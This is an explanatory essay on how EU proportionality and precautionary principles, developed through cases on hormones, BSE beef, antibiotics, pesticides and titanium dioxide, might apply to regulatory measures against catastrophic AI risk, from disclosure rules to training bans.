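# The proportionality principle in precautionary regulation and its application to AI

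## What do precaution and proportionality mean in law?

Under the precautionary principle, authorities may act against a serious possible harm before science has established it. Proportionality requires a public measure to be suitable, necessary and not excessive for its aim. In European Union (EU) law, an authority restricting a technology on uncertain evidence must satisfy both principles. Lawmakers have mostly applied these principles to pollution, pesticides, medicines and food. They now face a similar decision over advanced artificial intelligence (AI), where the feared harm is very large, experts dispute the evidence, and proposed measures range from a duty to publish information to a ban on training new models.

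### Acting before proof

*Precautionary principle*, by Germany's federal environment agency (Umweltbundesamt), distinguishes precaution from the older duty of danger prevention. Danger prevention applies when damage is foreseeable with reasonable probability. Precaution applies earlier, when knowledge of the damage's nature, extent, probability or cause is incomplete but the existing findings give cause for concern. The state then needs plausible or serious indications of a risk, but it need not be convinced that the risk is real. It may leave the polluter to refute the suspicion.

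The German name is *Vorsorgeprinzip*, roughly "foresight principle". Bourguignon (2015), in *The precautionary principle*, a study for the European Parliament's research service, traces the principle to the drafting of air-pollution law in the 1970s. Aronson, in *When I use a word . . . . The Precautionary Principle*, also finds it in German clean-air legislation of the 1960s, and dates its first appearance in English to 1982. The Federal Immission Control Act of March 1974 is an early example. Its stated purposes include preventing harmful environmental effects from arising, according to the Umweltbundesamt's *Federal Immissions Control Act Event*.

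The idea moved from Germany into international agreements, and its wording changed. Ministers of the North Sea states accepted in 1987 that they might have to control dangerous substances before there was clear evidence of a causal link. In 1990 they promised to act even where no scientific evidence proved a causal link. The best-known version, Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), is more guarded. Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", governments may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures". The principle does not require any particular action, and it limits the measures it covers by cost.

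The EU adopted the precautionary principle in the Maastricht Treaty of 1992. It is now in Article 191 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (European Union, 2012). Article 191(2) bases environmental policy on the principle but does not define it. Under Article 191(3), the EU must also take account of the available scientific data and of the potential benefits and costs of "action or lack of action". The article concerns only the environment, but EU judges have applied the principle more widely. Bourguignon cites *Artegodan*, a 2002 case about medicines, in which the EU's lower court called precaution a general principle that also protects public health and safety, and gave those interests precedence over economic ones.

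Garnett and Parsons (2017), in *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle*, sort formulations of the precautionary principle by how much they demand. On a weak reading, uncertainty does not excuse inaction, and bans are very rare. On a moderate reading, uncertainty justifies action if someone can show a sufficiently serious threat; a ban is possible as a last resort, and authorities revisit it as evidence arrives. On a strong reading, the activity is forbidden until its proponent shows that it is safe. Garnett and Parsons place the Rio Declaration at the weak end and the European Commission's 2000 guidance in the middle. The choice of reading matters for AI because a developer who had to prove a new model safe before training it might never be able to start.

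### Limiting what the state may do

Proportionality is older and began as a restraint on the police. The Prussian legal code of 1794 told the police to keep public peace, safety and order and to avert impending danger, and officials later stretched that clause to cover public welfare. In 1879 Berlin's police headquarters issued a regulation to protect the view of a war memorial on the Kreuzberg, a hill near the city, and then refused a landowner permission to build a four-storey house nearby. The Prussian Higher Administrative Court held the regulation invalid on 14 June 1882.

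Galetta (2022), in *The EU law principle of proportionality and judicial review*, treats the Kreuzberg judgment as a milestone for proportionality, which describes its influence better than its reasoning. Durner's *Kreuzbergerkenntnis* explains that the landowner won because the police had no statutory power to protect a view, and that the rulings on proportionality came later. Galetta cites two from 1886, in which the same court examined whether police measures had gone further than their objective required. The jurist Fritz Fleiner later gave the idea its popular form, that the police should not shoot at sparrows with cannons.

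According to Galetta, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, borrowed the principle from German law in the 1950s and 1960s. Remien (2012) adds in *Principle of Proportionality* that it became important for reviewing the acts of the European institutions only from 1970. Today Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union forbids EU action that exceeds "what is necessary to achieve the objectives of the Treaties", and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights applies the same principle to restrictions on rights. Because proportionality is a general principle of EU law, it ranks above ordinary EU legislation, and the Court can annul a regulation or directive that breaches it.

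German lawyers divide the test into three steps, and EU lawyers have largely followed them.

The first requirement is suitability, which means that the measure must be able to contribute to its aim. This is easy to satisfy because the measure need not achieve its aim in full. Arai-Takahashi notes in *Proportionality* (1999) that German courts have found very few measures unsuitable.

The court next considers necessity, asking whether a less restrictive measure would achieve the aim equally well. A milder measure that protects less does not count as an alternative. Judges consider the options as they stood when the authority made its decision. Arai-Takahashi writes that a gentler solution discovered years later does not by itself make the original decision unlawful.

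The last step is balancing, in which the court asks whether the burdens are out of proportion to the benefit sought. *Proportionality*, a glossary entry by ACA-Europe, the association of Europe's supreme administrative courts, describes this step as requiring the benefit to exceed the harm, which is close to a cost-benefit test. The Court of Justice requires only that the disadvantages not be "disproportionate". In Remien's reading of its case law, balancing plays only a marginal role, and the Court usually decides cases on necessity.

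### The Fedesa judgment

The standard wording comes from the Court of Justice's 1990 judgment in *The Queen v Minister of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food*, known as *Fedesa* after a European animal-health federation. In 1988 the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, banned the use of certain hormones in livestock farming. Fedesa, several manufacturers and others challenged the ban in the English High Court, which referred the question of the ban's validity to the Court of Justice.

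The Court held that a prohibition of an economic activity is lawful only if it is "appropriate and necessary in order to achieve the objectives legitimately pursued". If more than one suitable measure is available, the legislature must choose "the least onerous". Even then, the harm the measure does "must not be disproportionate to the aims pursued".

The challengers called the ban unsuitable because nobody could enforce it and a dangerous black market would follow, and unnecessary because information and advice would calm consumers' fears. They also said that the traders' financial losses were excessive. The Court rejected all three arguments. It reasoned that inspectors had other means of control, and that allowing only some of the hormones would have required costly checks of doubtful effect. It held that the Council was entitled to conclude that labelling and consumer information could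 not remove the trade barriers between countries with different hormone rules, given the requirements of health protection. It also found the ban's objectives important enough to justify "even substantial negative financial consequences for certain traders".

The standard of review made these answers possible. The legislature has wide discretion in agricultural policy, so the Court would set the ban aside only if it was "manifestly inappropriate". This is limited review, in which judges overturn a measure only for manifest error, misuse of power or a clear excess of discretion. The challengers said that scientific evidence showed the five disputed hormones were safe. The Court declined to investigate that claim because it was enough for the Court that national authorities had disagreed about the danger.

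The test is strict as worded, but the Court applied it leniently in *Fedesa*. The case is also an imperfect precedent for precaution, because the Court decided it before the precautionary principle entered the treaties and the ban served the common market as well as health. Remien finds that the Court examines member states' restrictions more closely than the EU's own and expects the state to prove that they are proportionate. In several such cases, the Court found an outright ban unjustified because a label would have been enough.

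### A suspect sweetener

Suppose soft-drink makers have used a certain sweetener for years. Two animal studies now link it to liver damage, and hospitals report a handful of unexplained cases among people who consumed a lot of it. Nobody knows how the sweetener might cause this damage. A health ministry is considering a warning label, a limit on the dose per litre, or a ban. The precautionary principle allows the ministry to act on this evidence but does not determine which option it should choose.

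Before anyone can apply the test, the ministry has to set its chosen level of protection, meaning the amount of risk that political authorities decide society should accept. Suppose it decides that adults should be able to judge the risk for themselves. The dose limit and the ban would then fail the necessity step, because a label achieves that aim and is less restrictive.

If the ministry instead decides that no child should run a raised risk of liver disease from ordinary drinks, all the options are still suitable, because each would reduce the danger somewhat. But small children do not read labels, so the label no longer protects equally well, which leaves the limit and the ban. If the animals showed no damage below a certain dose, a limit set far below that dose may protect children as well as a ban would, and the ban is unnecessary. If damage appeared at every dose tested, only the ban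 achieves the aim.

Even then, the ban must pass the balancing test. Producers who can switch to another sweetener lose little, and children's health easily outweighs the producers' costs. The answer could change if the additive were a preservative that kept dangerous bacteria out of food. Banning it might make more people ill than it protected, so the burden could be excessive even though no milder measure would remove the suspected risk.

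Without precaution, the ministry would have to wait until researchers had confirmed the link, by which time more people might be ill. If the law recognised precaution but not proportionality, the same two animal studies could support a label, a ban or anything between, and officials would have no legal reason to prefer the milder course. According to the Umweltbundesamt, the state need not wait for certainty, but its response, which can range from gathering information to prohibiting an activity, must be proportionate. Under the European Commission's guidance of 2000, precautionary measures must likewise be proportionate to the chosen level of protection, according to EUR-Lex's summary, *The precautionary principle*.

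### From additives to AI

AI catastrophe here means mass death or permanent loss of human control caused by advanced AI, through misuse or the system's own conduct. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) gives an example of each: people using AI to create bioweapons, and humans losing control over advanced systems. The definition excludes fraud, discrimination and job losses, however serious.

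Proportionality already governs what EU regulators may ask of AI companies. Since August 2025 the EU AI Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate the systemic risks of those models. How much evaluation the law can justify is unsettled, as *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) points out. The same question arises for every other measure that governments might take against AI catastrophe. Six of them, in rising order of burden, form a ladder:

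1. Disclosure: the developer must publish, or report to an authority, what its models can do and what safety measures it takes.
2. Mandatory risk assessment: the developer must examine how a model could cause serious harm and document how it will reduce the danger.
3. Outside testing: the developer must give independent evaluators access to the model so that they can look for dangerous capabilities.
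4. Licensing: the developer may not train or release a covered model until an authority approves.
5. Timed pause: the developer must stop training covered models until a fixed date.
6. Training ban: the developer may not train models above a stated capability or compute limit, and the prohibition has no set end date.

Deciding who is "covered" by a rule is a design choice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes thresholds as the standard way to match obligations to risk, so that heavier duties fall only on some developers. A common candidate for an AI threshold is training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. But the report warns that thresholds favour what regulators can measure over the risk itself. A badly placed threshold can make even a light duty disproportionate for a small firm, or exempt a dangerous model from a heavy duty.

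The order of the ladder is also approximate, since a two-month pause might cost a developer less than years under a slow licensing authority. Disclosure, risk assessment and outside testing produce evidence about the danger, whereas a ban may prevent the harm without reducing the uncertainty.

Courts have ruled on few AI measures of this kind, so the older cases apply only by analogy. If judges followed *Fedesa*, a government defending a licensing scheme would have to explain why outside testing could not achieve its chosen level of protection equally well. A government defending a training ban would have to explain why none of the five milder measures would do, alone or in combination, and why the benefits society would give up are not out of proportion to the danger avoided. How convincing those explanations are will depend on how likely AI catastrophe is and how good the evidence for it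 is.

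## What did the European Commission's 2000 communication require?

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), which lawyers often call COM(2000) 1, is the fullest official explanation of how to apply the principle in the EU. The Commission is the EU's executive, which proposes EU laws and adopts many detailed rules itself. The communication separates the decision whether to act against an uncertain risk from the decision about what action to take, and applies proportionality to the second.

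### Food scares and trade disputes

The communication followed a decade of food scares. Mad cow disease (BSE) had spread from cattle to people, and in 1999 dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, had contaminated Belgian animal feed. Environment commissioner Margot Wallström referred to both when presenting the communication to the European Parliament, according to CORDIS's *Communication on precautionary principle now adopted*. The European Commission attributed a loss of public confidence to decisions made, or not made, without full scientific support in its accompanying press release, *Commission adopts Communication on Precautionary Principle* (2000).

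Trading partners had the opposite complaint. In 1998, the EU lost a World Trade Organization (WTO) case over its ban on hormones in beef, which the Court of Justice had upheld in *Fedesa*. The Commission wanted to defend precaution against attacks from industry, the United States and the WTO, according to European Sources Online's *The European Commission unveiled its long-awaited policy paper on the precautionary principle* (2000). But it also accepted part of the criticism, and one of its stated aims was to stop governments from using precaution as a "disguised form of protectionism".

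The communication is guidance, and the European Commission wrote that it would "in no way" modify the Treaty or EU legislation. It describes how the Commission intends to act and imposes no duties on Parliament, the Council or national governments. However, EU courts generally hold an institution to its published guidelines unless it can justify departing from them. Times Higher Education reported that the EU's lower court largely reaffirmed the communication's principles in 2002. In *Bayer CropScience v Commission* (2018), a case about insecticides, the same court (the General Court) checked the Commission's conduct against the communication's "requirements". A Commission measure on AI that relied on precaution would probably face the same check. A national ban would not be checked against the communication, but it would still have to satisfy proportionality wherever EU law applied.

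### Whether to act

An authority may invoke precaution only after it has identified a potentially harmful effect of a product, process or phenomenon. Scientists must also have evaluated the available data as completely as possible and still be unable to determine the risk with sufficient certainty.

The European Commission expects scientists to attempt four steps before anyone acts. They should identify the hazard, work out how severe its effects are and how these vary with the dose, estimate how likely people or the environment are to be exposed, and combine the results into an estimate of the risk. They may be unable to complete every step, but they should report how reliable their results are. The second step would be awkward for AI because a model has no obvious equivalent of a dose, and training compute is at best a rough substitute.

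Toxicologists allow for uncertainty, for example by applying a safety factor when they set an acceptable daily intake. The Commission treats this as part of ordinary scientific assessment. It reserves the precautionary principle for decision-makers who face uncertainty that such adjustments cannot account for.

Under the communication, an authority should not refuse to act merely because it lacks proof of cause and effect or a "quantitative evaluation of the probability" of harm. It should also take "due account" of advice that only a minority of scientists support, provided that the minority has recognised credibility and reputation. On this reasoning, a regulator could not dismiss warnings of AI catastrophe just because researchers disagree about the risk or cannot agree on its probability. But it would not have to adopt the minority's conclusion, and EU judges do not accept a risk based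 on conjecture alone.

Meeting the three conditions permits action but does not require it. The Commission calls the decision "eminently political" because it depends on how much risk a society will accept. The right response may be to do nothing, fund research or inform the public. A state research programme on AI risk would therefore count as a precautionary response, even though it falls below the first rung of the ladder.

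### How to act

Once an authority decides to act, its measure should be proportionate to the chosen level of protection, non-discriminatory, and consistent with similar measures. The authority should examine the costs and benefits and review the measure as science develops. It may also assign responsibility for producing the missing evidence. The European Commission applies most of these criteria to all risk management and wrote that precaution is "no excuse" for departing from them.

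Section 6.3.1 of the communication deals with proportionality. A measure must make it possible to achieve the appropriate level of protection, but it must not aim at zero risk, "something which rarely exists". Authorities should consider less restrictive alternatives that protect equally well, such as treatment, reduced exposure, tighter controls, provisional limits and recommendations to people at risk. They should also consider replacing the dangerous product or process with a safer one.

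The Commission has no general preference for or against bans. It says a total ban may be disproportionate in some cases and the "sole possible response" in others. It also observes that an incomplete risk assessment can leave authorities with fewer options. A regulator who cannot tell which models are dangerous does not know where to cap training compute, just as the health ministry could not set a dose limit for the sweetener without knowing a harmless dose. Ignorance can therefore strengthen the case for a ban, which gives developers who oppose one a reason to support research into the danger.

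Authorities must also consider delayed harm, including effects that appear only after ten or twenty years or that fall on future generations. The Commission, which had ecosystems particularly in mind, reasoned that people can reduce such risks only at the time of exposure, "that is to say immediately". The same argument would apply to a permanent loss of control over AI if there were a point after which nobody could correct the mistake.

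Non-discrimination means treating comparable situations alike unless there are objective grounds for treating them differently. A rule that covered American models but exempted equally capable European ones would need such grounds.

The last criterion concerns the burden of proof. For medicines, pesticides and food additives, the law already presumes danger until the company shows otherwise. The Commission accepts that a precautionary measure may shift the burden to the company in other fields, but only case by case. Even where prior approval is required, it allows an unapproved substance to be used exceptionally in tests. An AI licensing scheme would need a similar exception, because developers cannot test a model before they have trained it.

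### Provisional measures under WTO law

Precautionary measures should last as long as the science is incomplete and the risk remains too high for society to accept. International trade law has a more exact version of this rule in the Agreement on Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS Agreement), which covers food safety and animal and plant health. Governments must normally base such measures on sufficient scientific evidence. Article 5.7 lets them act provisionally "where relevant scientific evidence is insufficient". In a dispute over Japanese agricultural measures, the WTO's Appellate Body set out four conditions, which the European Commission reproduced in an annex:

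1. The relevant scientific information is insufficient.
2. The government bases the measure on the pertinent information that is available.
3. The government seeks the additional information needed for a more objective risk assessment.
4. The government reviews the measure within a reasonable period.

A government must meet all of these conditions to rely on the exception. The length of a reasonable period depends on the case, including how hard the missing information is to obtain. The Commission stresses that "provisional" refers to the state of knowledge, not to a calendar date. It adds that governments should not be able to use budget constraints or political priorities to excuse excessive delay.

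The SPS Agreement does not cover the training of AI models, but by analogy, the lack of an end date would not by itself rule out a training ban. The government would have to pursue research that might make the ban unnecessary, and reconsider the ban in light of the results. A timed pause fits this reasoning imperfectly, because it expires on a fixed date regardless of what researchers have learned by then.

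### The chosen level of protection

In its 2000 communication, the European Commission required precautionary measures to be proportionate to the chosen level of protection, rather than to the probability of harm. Choosing that level is a political decision.

Suppose two governments estimate that a technology has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of starting a deadly epidemic. The first has chosen to tolerate annual risks of up to 1 in 100, so it has no reason to act. The second tolerates no more than 1 in 100,000, so it needs a measure that cuts the risk at least a hundredfold. Outside testing that halved the risk, or licensing that cut it tenfold, would not count as a less restrictive alternative for the second government, because neither would lower the risk to the level it has chosen.

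An authority needs some idea of a risk's probability to judge whether the risk is acceptable. In *Bayer*, the General Court of the European Union described the political choice as setting a "critical probability threshold" for harm and the degree of harm that society will not accept. Authorities may consider how severe the damage would be, whether it is reversible and whether it might appear late. Under this approach, a government could set a far lower probability threshold for AI catastrophe than for a harm it could repair.

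This seems to let the regulator decide the outcome in advance. A government that wanted a training ban could announce that it tolerates almost no risk of AI catastrophe. Every milder measure would then protect less well than the ban, so the ban would pass the necessity step almost automatically.

The bar on zero risk does little to prevent excessive regulation, because a government can choose a level just above zero. The consistency criterion is more useful. Where scientists lack the data to characterise a risk, the European Commission wants measures to be comparable in "nature and scope" with those in equivalent areas where the data are complete. A government that tolerates some risk of a laboratory-made pandemic would have to explain why it tolerates much less risk from AI. It could point to a real difference between the dangers, or tighten its laboratory rules as well.

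Consistency has, however, proved hard to rely on in court. The pesticide maker Syngenta complained in *Bayer* that the Commission had approved another insecticide without applying the newer scientific standards. The General Court of the European Union called the Commission's wording on consistency "very general, even vague". It found that older rules governed the other approval, and that a single example would not have established a practice anyway.

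The cost-benefit criterion also requires the authority to compare the likely consequences of acting and of not acting, in the short and long term. The measure must bring an "overall advantage" in reducing risk to an acceptable level. The comparison includes non-economic effects. EU law gives priority to health, but this would not always favour restricting AI, because a training ban that slowed medical research would harm health as well as profits.

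Under the case law of the General Court of the European Union, officials must at least inform themselves about the likely effects and take them into account, but they need not produce a precise calculation or a formal report. In *BASF Agro*, decided on the same day as *Bayer*, the court annulled restrictions on the insecticide fipronil because the Commission had not compared action with inaction, according to the court's *The General Court confirms the validity of the restrictions* (2018).

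The objection is therefore partly right. Neither criterion limits the level of protection a government may choose, but the government must justify that level in light of how it treats similar dangers and show that it considered the measure's costs. A well-argued training ban might meet both criteria, though a careless one would be vulnerable on both.

### Does the guidance reach AI?

The European Commission's communication concerns risks to the environment and to human, animal and plant health. An engineered pandemic threatens human health whether or not its makers used AI. A permanent loss of human control is harder to classify if it kills nobody at first. The case law lets governments apply the principle somewhat more broadly, since *Artegodan* extended it to safety as well as health. EUR-Lex's summary of the communication also mentions consumer policy.

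In its *Comments to the European Commission Regarding the European Innovation Act* (2025), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, complains that the precautionary principle guides the EU AI Act and the EU's data protection law. This claim concerns the attitude behind the legislation and does not show that a court would extend the principle to every AI risk. A government's safest defense of an AI measure would be to point to deaths and injuries.

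### The innovation principle and later changes

The Commission does not appear to have revised the communication since 2000, and EUR-Lex still presents it as the common guidelines. The main qualification is the "innovation principle", under which officials should consider how new laws will affect research and innovation. Renda, Dell'Aquila and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of the State of Play of the Innovation Principle*, a study for the Commission, trace this principle to letters sent to successive Commission presidents in 2013 and 2014, in which a group of chief executives argued that precaution too often prevailed over innovation.

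The innovation principle entered the Commission's internal toolbox for preparing legislation in 2016, but the guidance is not mandatory. Precaution has a basis in the Treaty, whereas Renda and colleagues find that the innovation principle still lacks a clear legal basis. Of 219 impact assessments from 2020 to 2025, only 40 (18%) explicitly assessed effects on research and innovation, compared with the 35% an official review board reported for 2017–2018. The Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament nevertheless argues in *The innovation principle is a regulatory trojan horse from the industry* that the tool weakens precaution and that neither Parliament nor the Council ever debated it. Renda and colleagues note, however, that the Council supported the principle in 2016.

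The innovation principle does not legally displace the 2000 criteria, but it influences which proposals the Commission makes. Inf'OGM, a French outlet critical of genetic engineering, counted more than 200 mentions of innovation in the Commission's proposed Biotech Act and none of the precautionary principle. The Commission has also considered an "innovation stress test" for new legislation, which it described in *European Innovation Act* before proposing the act of that name in September 2026.

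A change to the Commission's procedures may matter more for AI. In April 2026 the Commission moved to further define when "urgency" justifies skipping an impact assessment, according to *The Commission wants Better Regulation, but for whom?* (2026), a statement by the European Environmental Bureau, which opposes the change. *Legal Opinion Food and Feed Safety Omnibus* (2026), published by the consumer group foodwatch on a package of food-law changes, argues that omitting the assessment breaches proportionality. Under the reasoning in *Bayer*, an emergency restriction on AI could survive without a formal assessment, but only if officials had in fact weighed the consequences of acting against those of waiting.

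## When have European courts upheld or struck down precautionary measures?

EU courts have rarely found a precautionary ban disproportionate. When they annul one, it is usually because the authority skipped an assessment or seriously misread the science. The leading cases concern beef, antibiotics, pesticides and the white pigment titanium dioxide.

### Limited review

Limited review explains most of these results. *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), a judgment of the Court of First Instance (now the General Court) about antibiotics in animal feed, sets out the standard. Under paragraphs 177 to 180, judges look only for manifest error, misuse of power or a clear excess of discretion when they review the authority's aims, the means it chose or the level of risk it considers unacceptable. Where the science is complex, they also defer to some extent on the facts, and they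 may not replace the authority's view of the evidence with their own.

Paragraphs 324 and 325 repeat the proportionality test from *Fedesa* and its rule that a farming measure is unlawful only if it is "manifestly inappropriate" to its objective. This rule makes a measure much harder to challenge. A sweetener manufacturer fighting a ban would have to show that the ministry was plainly wrong to think a dose limit would protect children less well. Showing that the limit would probably protect them equally well would not be enough.

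Challenging the science behind a measure is similarly difficult. In *Bayer*, the 2018 insecticide case, the General Court of the European Union required the challengers to present evidence strong enough to make the authority's factual assessment "implausible".

Judges are stricter about procedure. In paragraphs 181 to 183 of *Alpharma*, the Court of First Instance gave procedural safeguards extra weight because precaution lets an authority seriously harm a company on incomplete knowledge. The authority must examine all relevant aspects of the case carefully and impartially. Its scientific assessment must be as thorough as the circumstances allow and rest on excellent, independent and transparent advice.

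The court tied its lenient proportionality test to agricultural policy, whereas EU rules on AI rest mainly on the power to regulate the internal market. That difference probably matters little, because the pesticide law in *Bayer* rested on both the agricultural and internal market powers, and the General Court still applied the "manifestly inappropriate" standard. An EU restriction on AI would therefore probably receive limited review, while a national one could face the closer scrutiny that Remien describes.

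### The ban on British beef

On 20 March 1996, scientists advising the British government announced a possible link between BSE and a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal human brain disease. One week later the Commission banned the United Kingdom from exporting cattle, beef and products such as tallow and gelatin. The ban applied to exports to all countries because the Commission feared that beef sold elsewhere would re-enter the EU.

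In *The Queen v Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food* (1998), the Court of Justice upheld the EU ban on British beef exports, which the National Farmers' Union and several businesses had challenged. On the same day, it rejected the British government's own challenge to the ban in Case C-180/96.

The available data suggested that BSE might pass to humans, but the Commission's veterinary committee had concluded that they could not prove it. The committee recommended removing the bones from the carcasses of older cattle, keeping meat and bone meal out of animal feed, and doing more research. These measures were much milder than a worldwide export ban. One member added that data from only nine cattle could not establish that muscle meat was safe.

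The Court of Justice held that the institutions could act under such uncertainty without waiting for the danger to become fully apparent. It then considered each product. Calves might have caught the disease from their mothers, and Britain had no system for tagging animals and tracking their movements. For beef, inspectors who began unannounced visits in May 1995 had found a significant proportion of slaughterhouses breaking the existing safety rules. For semen and embryos, the Court considered it enough that scientists had not definitively ruled out transmission from parent to offspring.

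The farmers had proposed a less restrictive measure, which was to certify or label meat from herds with no history of BSE. The Court explained why import controls could not fully prevent beef from returning through other countries, but it dealt with the remaining alternatives in one short paragraph. It held that a temporary general ban was not manifestly inappropriate, given the seriousness and urgency of the risk. The Commission had also pointed to about 2.5 billion ecus (the forerunner of the euro) in support measures, including income support for farmers. In its reasoning on proportionality, the Court neither mentioned that money nor estimated the industry's losses.

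On the ladder of AI measures, the beef ban most resembles a timed pause, although it had no fixed end date. The Commission imposed it in an emergency, after new evidence, and promised to review it. It later lifted the ban on semen after the veterinary committee gave an opinion. A government that halted training after an alarming discovery could defend itself on similar grounds, and could cite developers' failure to follow existing safety rules as a reason not to rely on those rules. The case offers less support for a training ban with no planned review.

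### Antibiotics in animal feed

In December 1998 the Council withdrew permission to use four antibiotics as growth promoters in animal feed. The same drugs treat human infections, and the Council feared that bacteria in farm animals would become resistant to them and pass the resistance on to people. Two of the four were virginiamycin, which only Pfizer produced, and bacitracin zinc, which Alpharma made. Both companies asked the Court of First Instance to annul the decision, and the court dismissed their actions on 11 September 2002.

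The scientific advice gave Pfizer a strong argument. Denmark had already banned virginiamycin, and the Commission had asked its Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition whether the ban was justified. According to Olivier Segnana's *The Precautionary Principle* (2002), the committee found no "immediate risk to public health in Denmark" and said that a full risk assessment would have to wait for evidence of how much resistance passes from livestock to people. Even the Danish laboratory whose report was the basis for the ban acknowledged that there was no acute threat, because Danish doctors were not yet using that class of antibiotic.

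The court held that the committee's role was advisory and that the Council could depart from its conclusion. But an institution that does so must give reasons of a scientific level "at least commensurate" with that of the opinion it rejects. The Council met this requirement partly by using the committee's own analysis, from which it drew a different conclusion.

A week after the committee's opinion, Denmark submitted a study on live rats with new evidence that resistance could transfer. The committee replied only that the study contained nothing new. The court refused to treat this reply as a scientific opinion, because the committee had given no reasons and had not followed its own rules of procedure. The institutions may act without a proper opinion only in exceptional circumstances, but the court found such circumstances here because the institutions already knew enough to evaluate the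 study. In *Alpharma*, the committee had not assessed bacitracin zinc at all, but the court accepted its opinions on the other antibiotics, together with reports by national and international bodies, as a substitute.

The court relied heavily on the irreversibility of antibiotic resistance in ruling on the merits. Pfizer argued that Danish hospitals were treating the relevant infections successfully, that new antibiotics could replace those lost to resistance, and that resistant bacteria endangered only patients with weakened immune systems. The court answered that resistance is "a virtually irreversible phenomenon" with long-term effects on public health. The institutions could therefore protect drugs that doctors rarely used at the time, keep as many treatments available as possible and put the most vulnerable patients first.

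The companies also lost on proportionality because the court did not find the withdrawal manifestly inappropriate. In *Pfizer*, it observed that farmers could raise animals without growth promoters, though at higher cost. The Council had described the ban as an interim measure that it might reconsider after further investigation.

If a scientific panel advised a government that AI poses no immediate risk of catastrophe, the reasoning in *Pfizer* would still allow the government to restrict AI, especially if it feared an irreversible loss of control. However, the government would have to give scientific reasons for departing from the panel's advice, and a minister's general alarm would not be enough. The analogy is weaker when it comes to what people would lose, because farmers had other ways of raising pigs and chickens, while people who wanted the benefits of a more capable model might have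 no substitute for it.

### Two pesticide judgments on one day

On 17 May 2018 the General Court decided two disputes over insecticides and bees. It upheld restrictions on three neonicotinoids, which spread through the tissues of a treated plant, but annulled most of the restrictions on another insecticide, fipronil. The different outcomes are unusually informative because the Commission had imposed both sets of restrictions within three months of each other in 2013.

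The neonicotinoid restrictions covered around 100 crops, with exceptions for greenhouses and for spraying after flowering, and banned all amateur use. Three studies had reported effects on bees at doses too low to kill them. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) then found high acute risks from drifting dust, nectar and pollen, and droplets that plants exude. It also found many gaps in the data.

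Because these substances already had EU approval, the Commission had to show that they no longer met the conditions for it. According to the General Court of the European Union, the Commission needed only solid evidence that reasonably raised doubts about whether the substances met the EU's rules on harm to bees, which the EU had tightened in 2011.

Bayer and Syngenta, the manufacturers, argued that the restrictions might harm bees by driving farmers back to older pesticides. The court accepted that some farmers would switch, but the companies' study dealt mainly with economic losses and did not examine the effect on bees. Four countries that had already suspended some uses had not reported environmental damage. Syngenta objected that "if one does not look one will not find", but the court allowed the Commission to treat the lack of reports as a sign that there was little or no damage.

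The court examined the science in some detail. EFSA had not assessed the spraying of leaves, so the Commission assumed that it was about as risky as treating seeds or soil. The Commission argued that the insecticide moves from sprayed leaves through the rest of the plant, but the court found that this argument relied on a single study of a different neonicotinoid and did not justify the assumption. The court accepted a second argument, that spray falls on the soil and the roots then absorb it, and upheld the restriction on that basis.

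The ruling on amateur use shows how much discretion limited review can leave the Commission. In one survey, 34% of respondents said that they read the instructions on pesticide labels only sometimes or never. The court concluded that the Commission could ban amateurs from using the insecticides outdoors. It also upheld the ban on indoor use because some people might buy an indoor product and use it in the garden, although it admitted that indoor use itself seemed unlikely to endanger bees.

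Bayer appealed and lost. In *Bayer CropScience and Bayer v Commission* (2021), the Court of Justice added that authorities may consider how feasible it is to check on users when deciding what risk is acceptable. The same reasoning could apply to AI models that anyone can download. A developer might offer terms of use as a milder alternative to a restriction, but a regulator that cannot tell whether users obey them would have grounds to argue that they offer less protection.

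### The duty to compare action with inaction

In the fipronil case, *BASF Agro*, the General Court of the European Union treated the Commission's failure to compare the effects of acting with those of not acting as a breach of the precautionary principle itself, which means the principle limits officials as well as empowering them.

In the neonicotinoid case, the court accepted modest evidence that the Commission had met its duty to examine the costs and benefits of acting. In January 2013 officials had sent the responsible commissioner an internal note. Its annex summarised the industry's study of the likely effects on the economy, jobs and the environment, reported calls for a total ban, and stated that the Commission had no complete overview of alternative products. On appeal, Bayer complained that accepting a four-bullet summary of an industry study had made that duty meaningless.

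The Court of Justice rejected that complaint and cast some doubt on the duty, noting that the pesticide law expressly required an assessment of the risk to bees but did not prescribe any particular way of examining the other effects. It rejected the complaint "even assuming" that the Commission had an independent obligation to compare action with inaction, so it did not settle whether the law imposes one. The Court also held that the Commission could assess unexamined uses itself without asking EFSA. This is in some tension with the insistence on independent experts in *Pfizer*, although the Court relied on the wording of the pesticide law, which makes consulting EFSA optional.

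An AI regulator would be unwise to skip comparing the likely effects of acting and of not acting. The kind of comparison that courts have accepted requires little work, and in the fipronil judgment the General Court annulled restrictions on the pesticide because the Commission had not made one. For a training ban, officials would at least have to set out the benefits that society would lose and explain what they expected to happen if training continued.

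Neither judgment had much practical effect on farming. BASF, which made fipronil, had already decided not to seek to renew its approval as a seed treatment, according to Agri-Pulse's *European court backs neonicotinoid restrictions*. In April 2018, a few weeks before the rulings, national experts had approved extending the neonicotinoid restrictions to all field crops, as Agence Europe reported in *General Court stresses principle of precaution to justify restrictions*.

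### Titanium dioxide

Titanium dioxide is a white pigment in paints, medicines, foods and toys. In 2016 a French government agency proposed that the EU classify it as a carcinogen, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification* (2025). The European Chemicals Agency's risk assessment committee preferred a lower category, "suspected" human carcinogen. The Commission adopted that classification for certain powders, and in 2020 suppliers and users of the pigment sued.

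The outcome depended on one study in which rats inhaled the dust. *Titanium dioxide* (2025), an analysis by the Belgian law firm Altius, explains that the committee did not properly consider the particles' density when it interpreted the results. Density matters because fine particles clump together, and loose clumps fill more of the lung than the same weight of solid material. If the dust had overloaded the rats' lungs, their tumours would be weaker evidence that the substance itself causes cancer. In November 2022 the General Court found a manifest error and annulled the classification.

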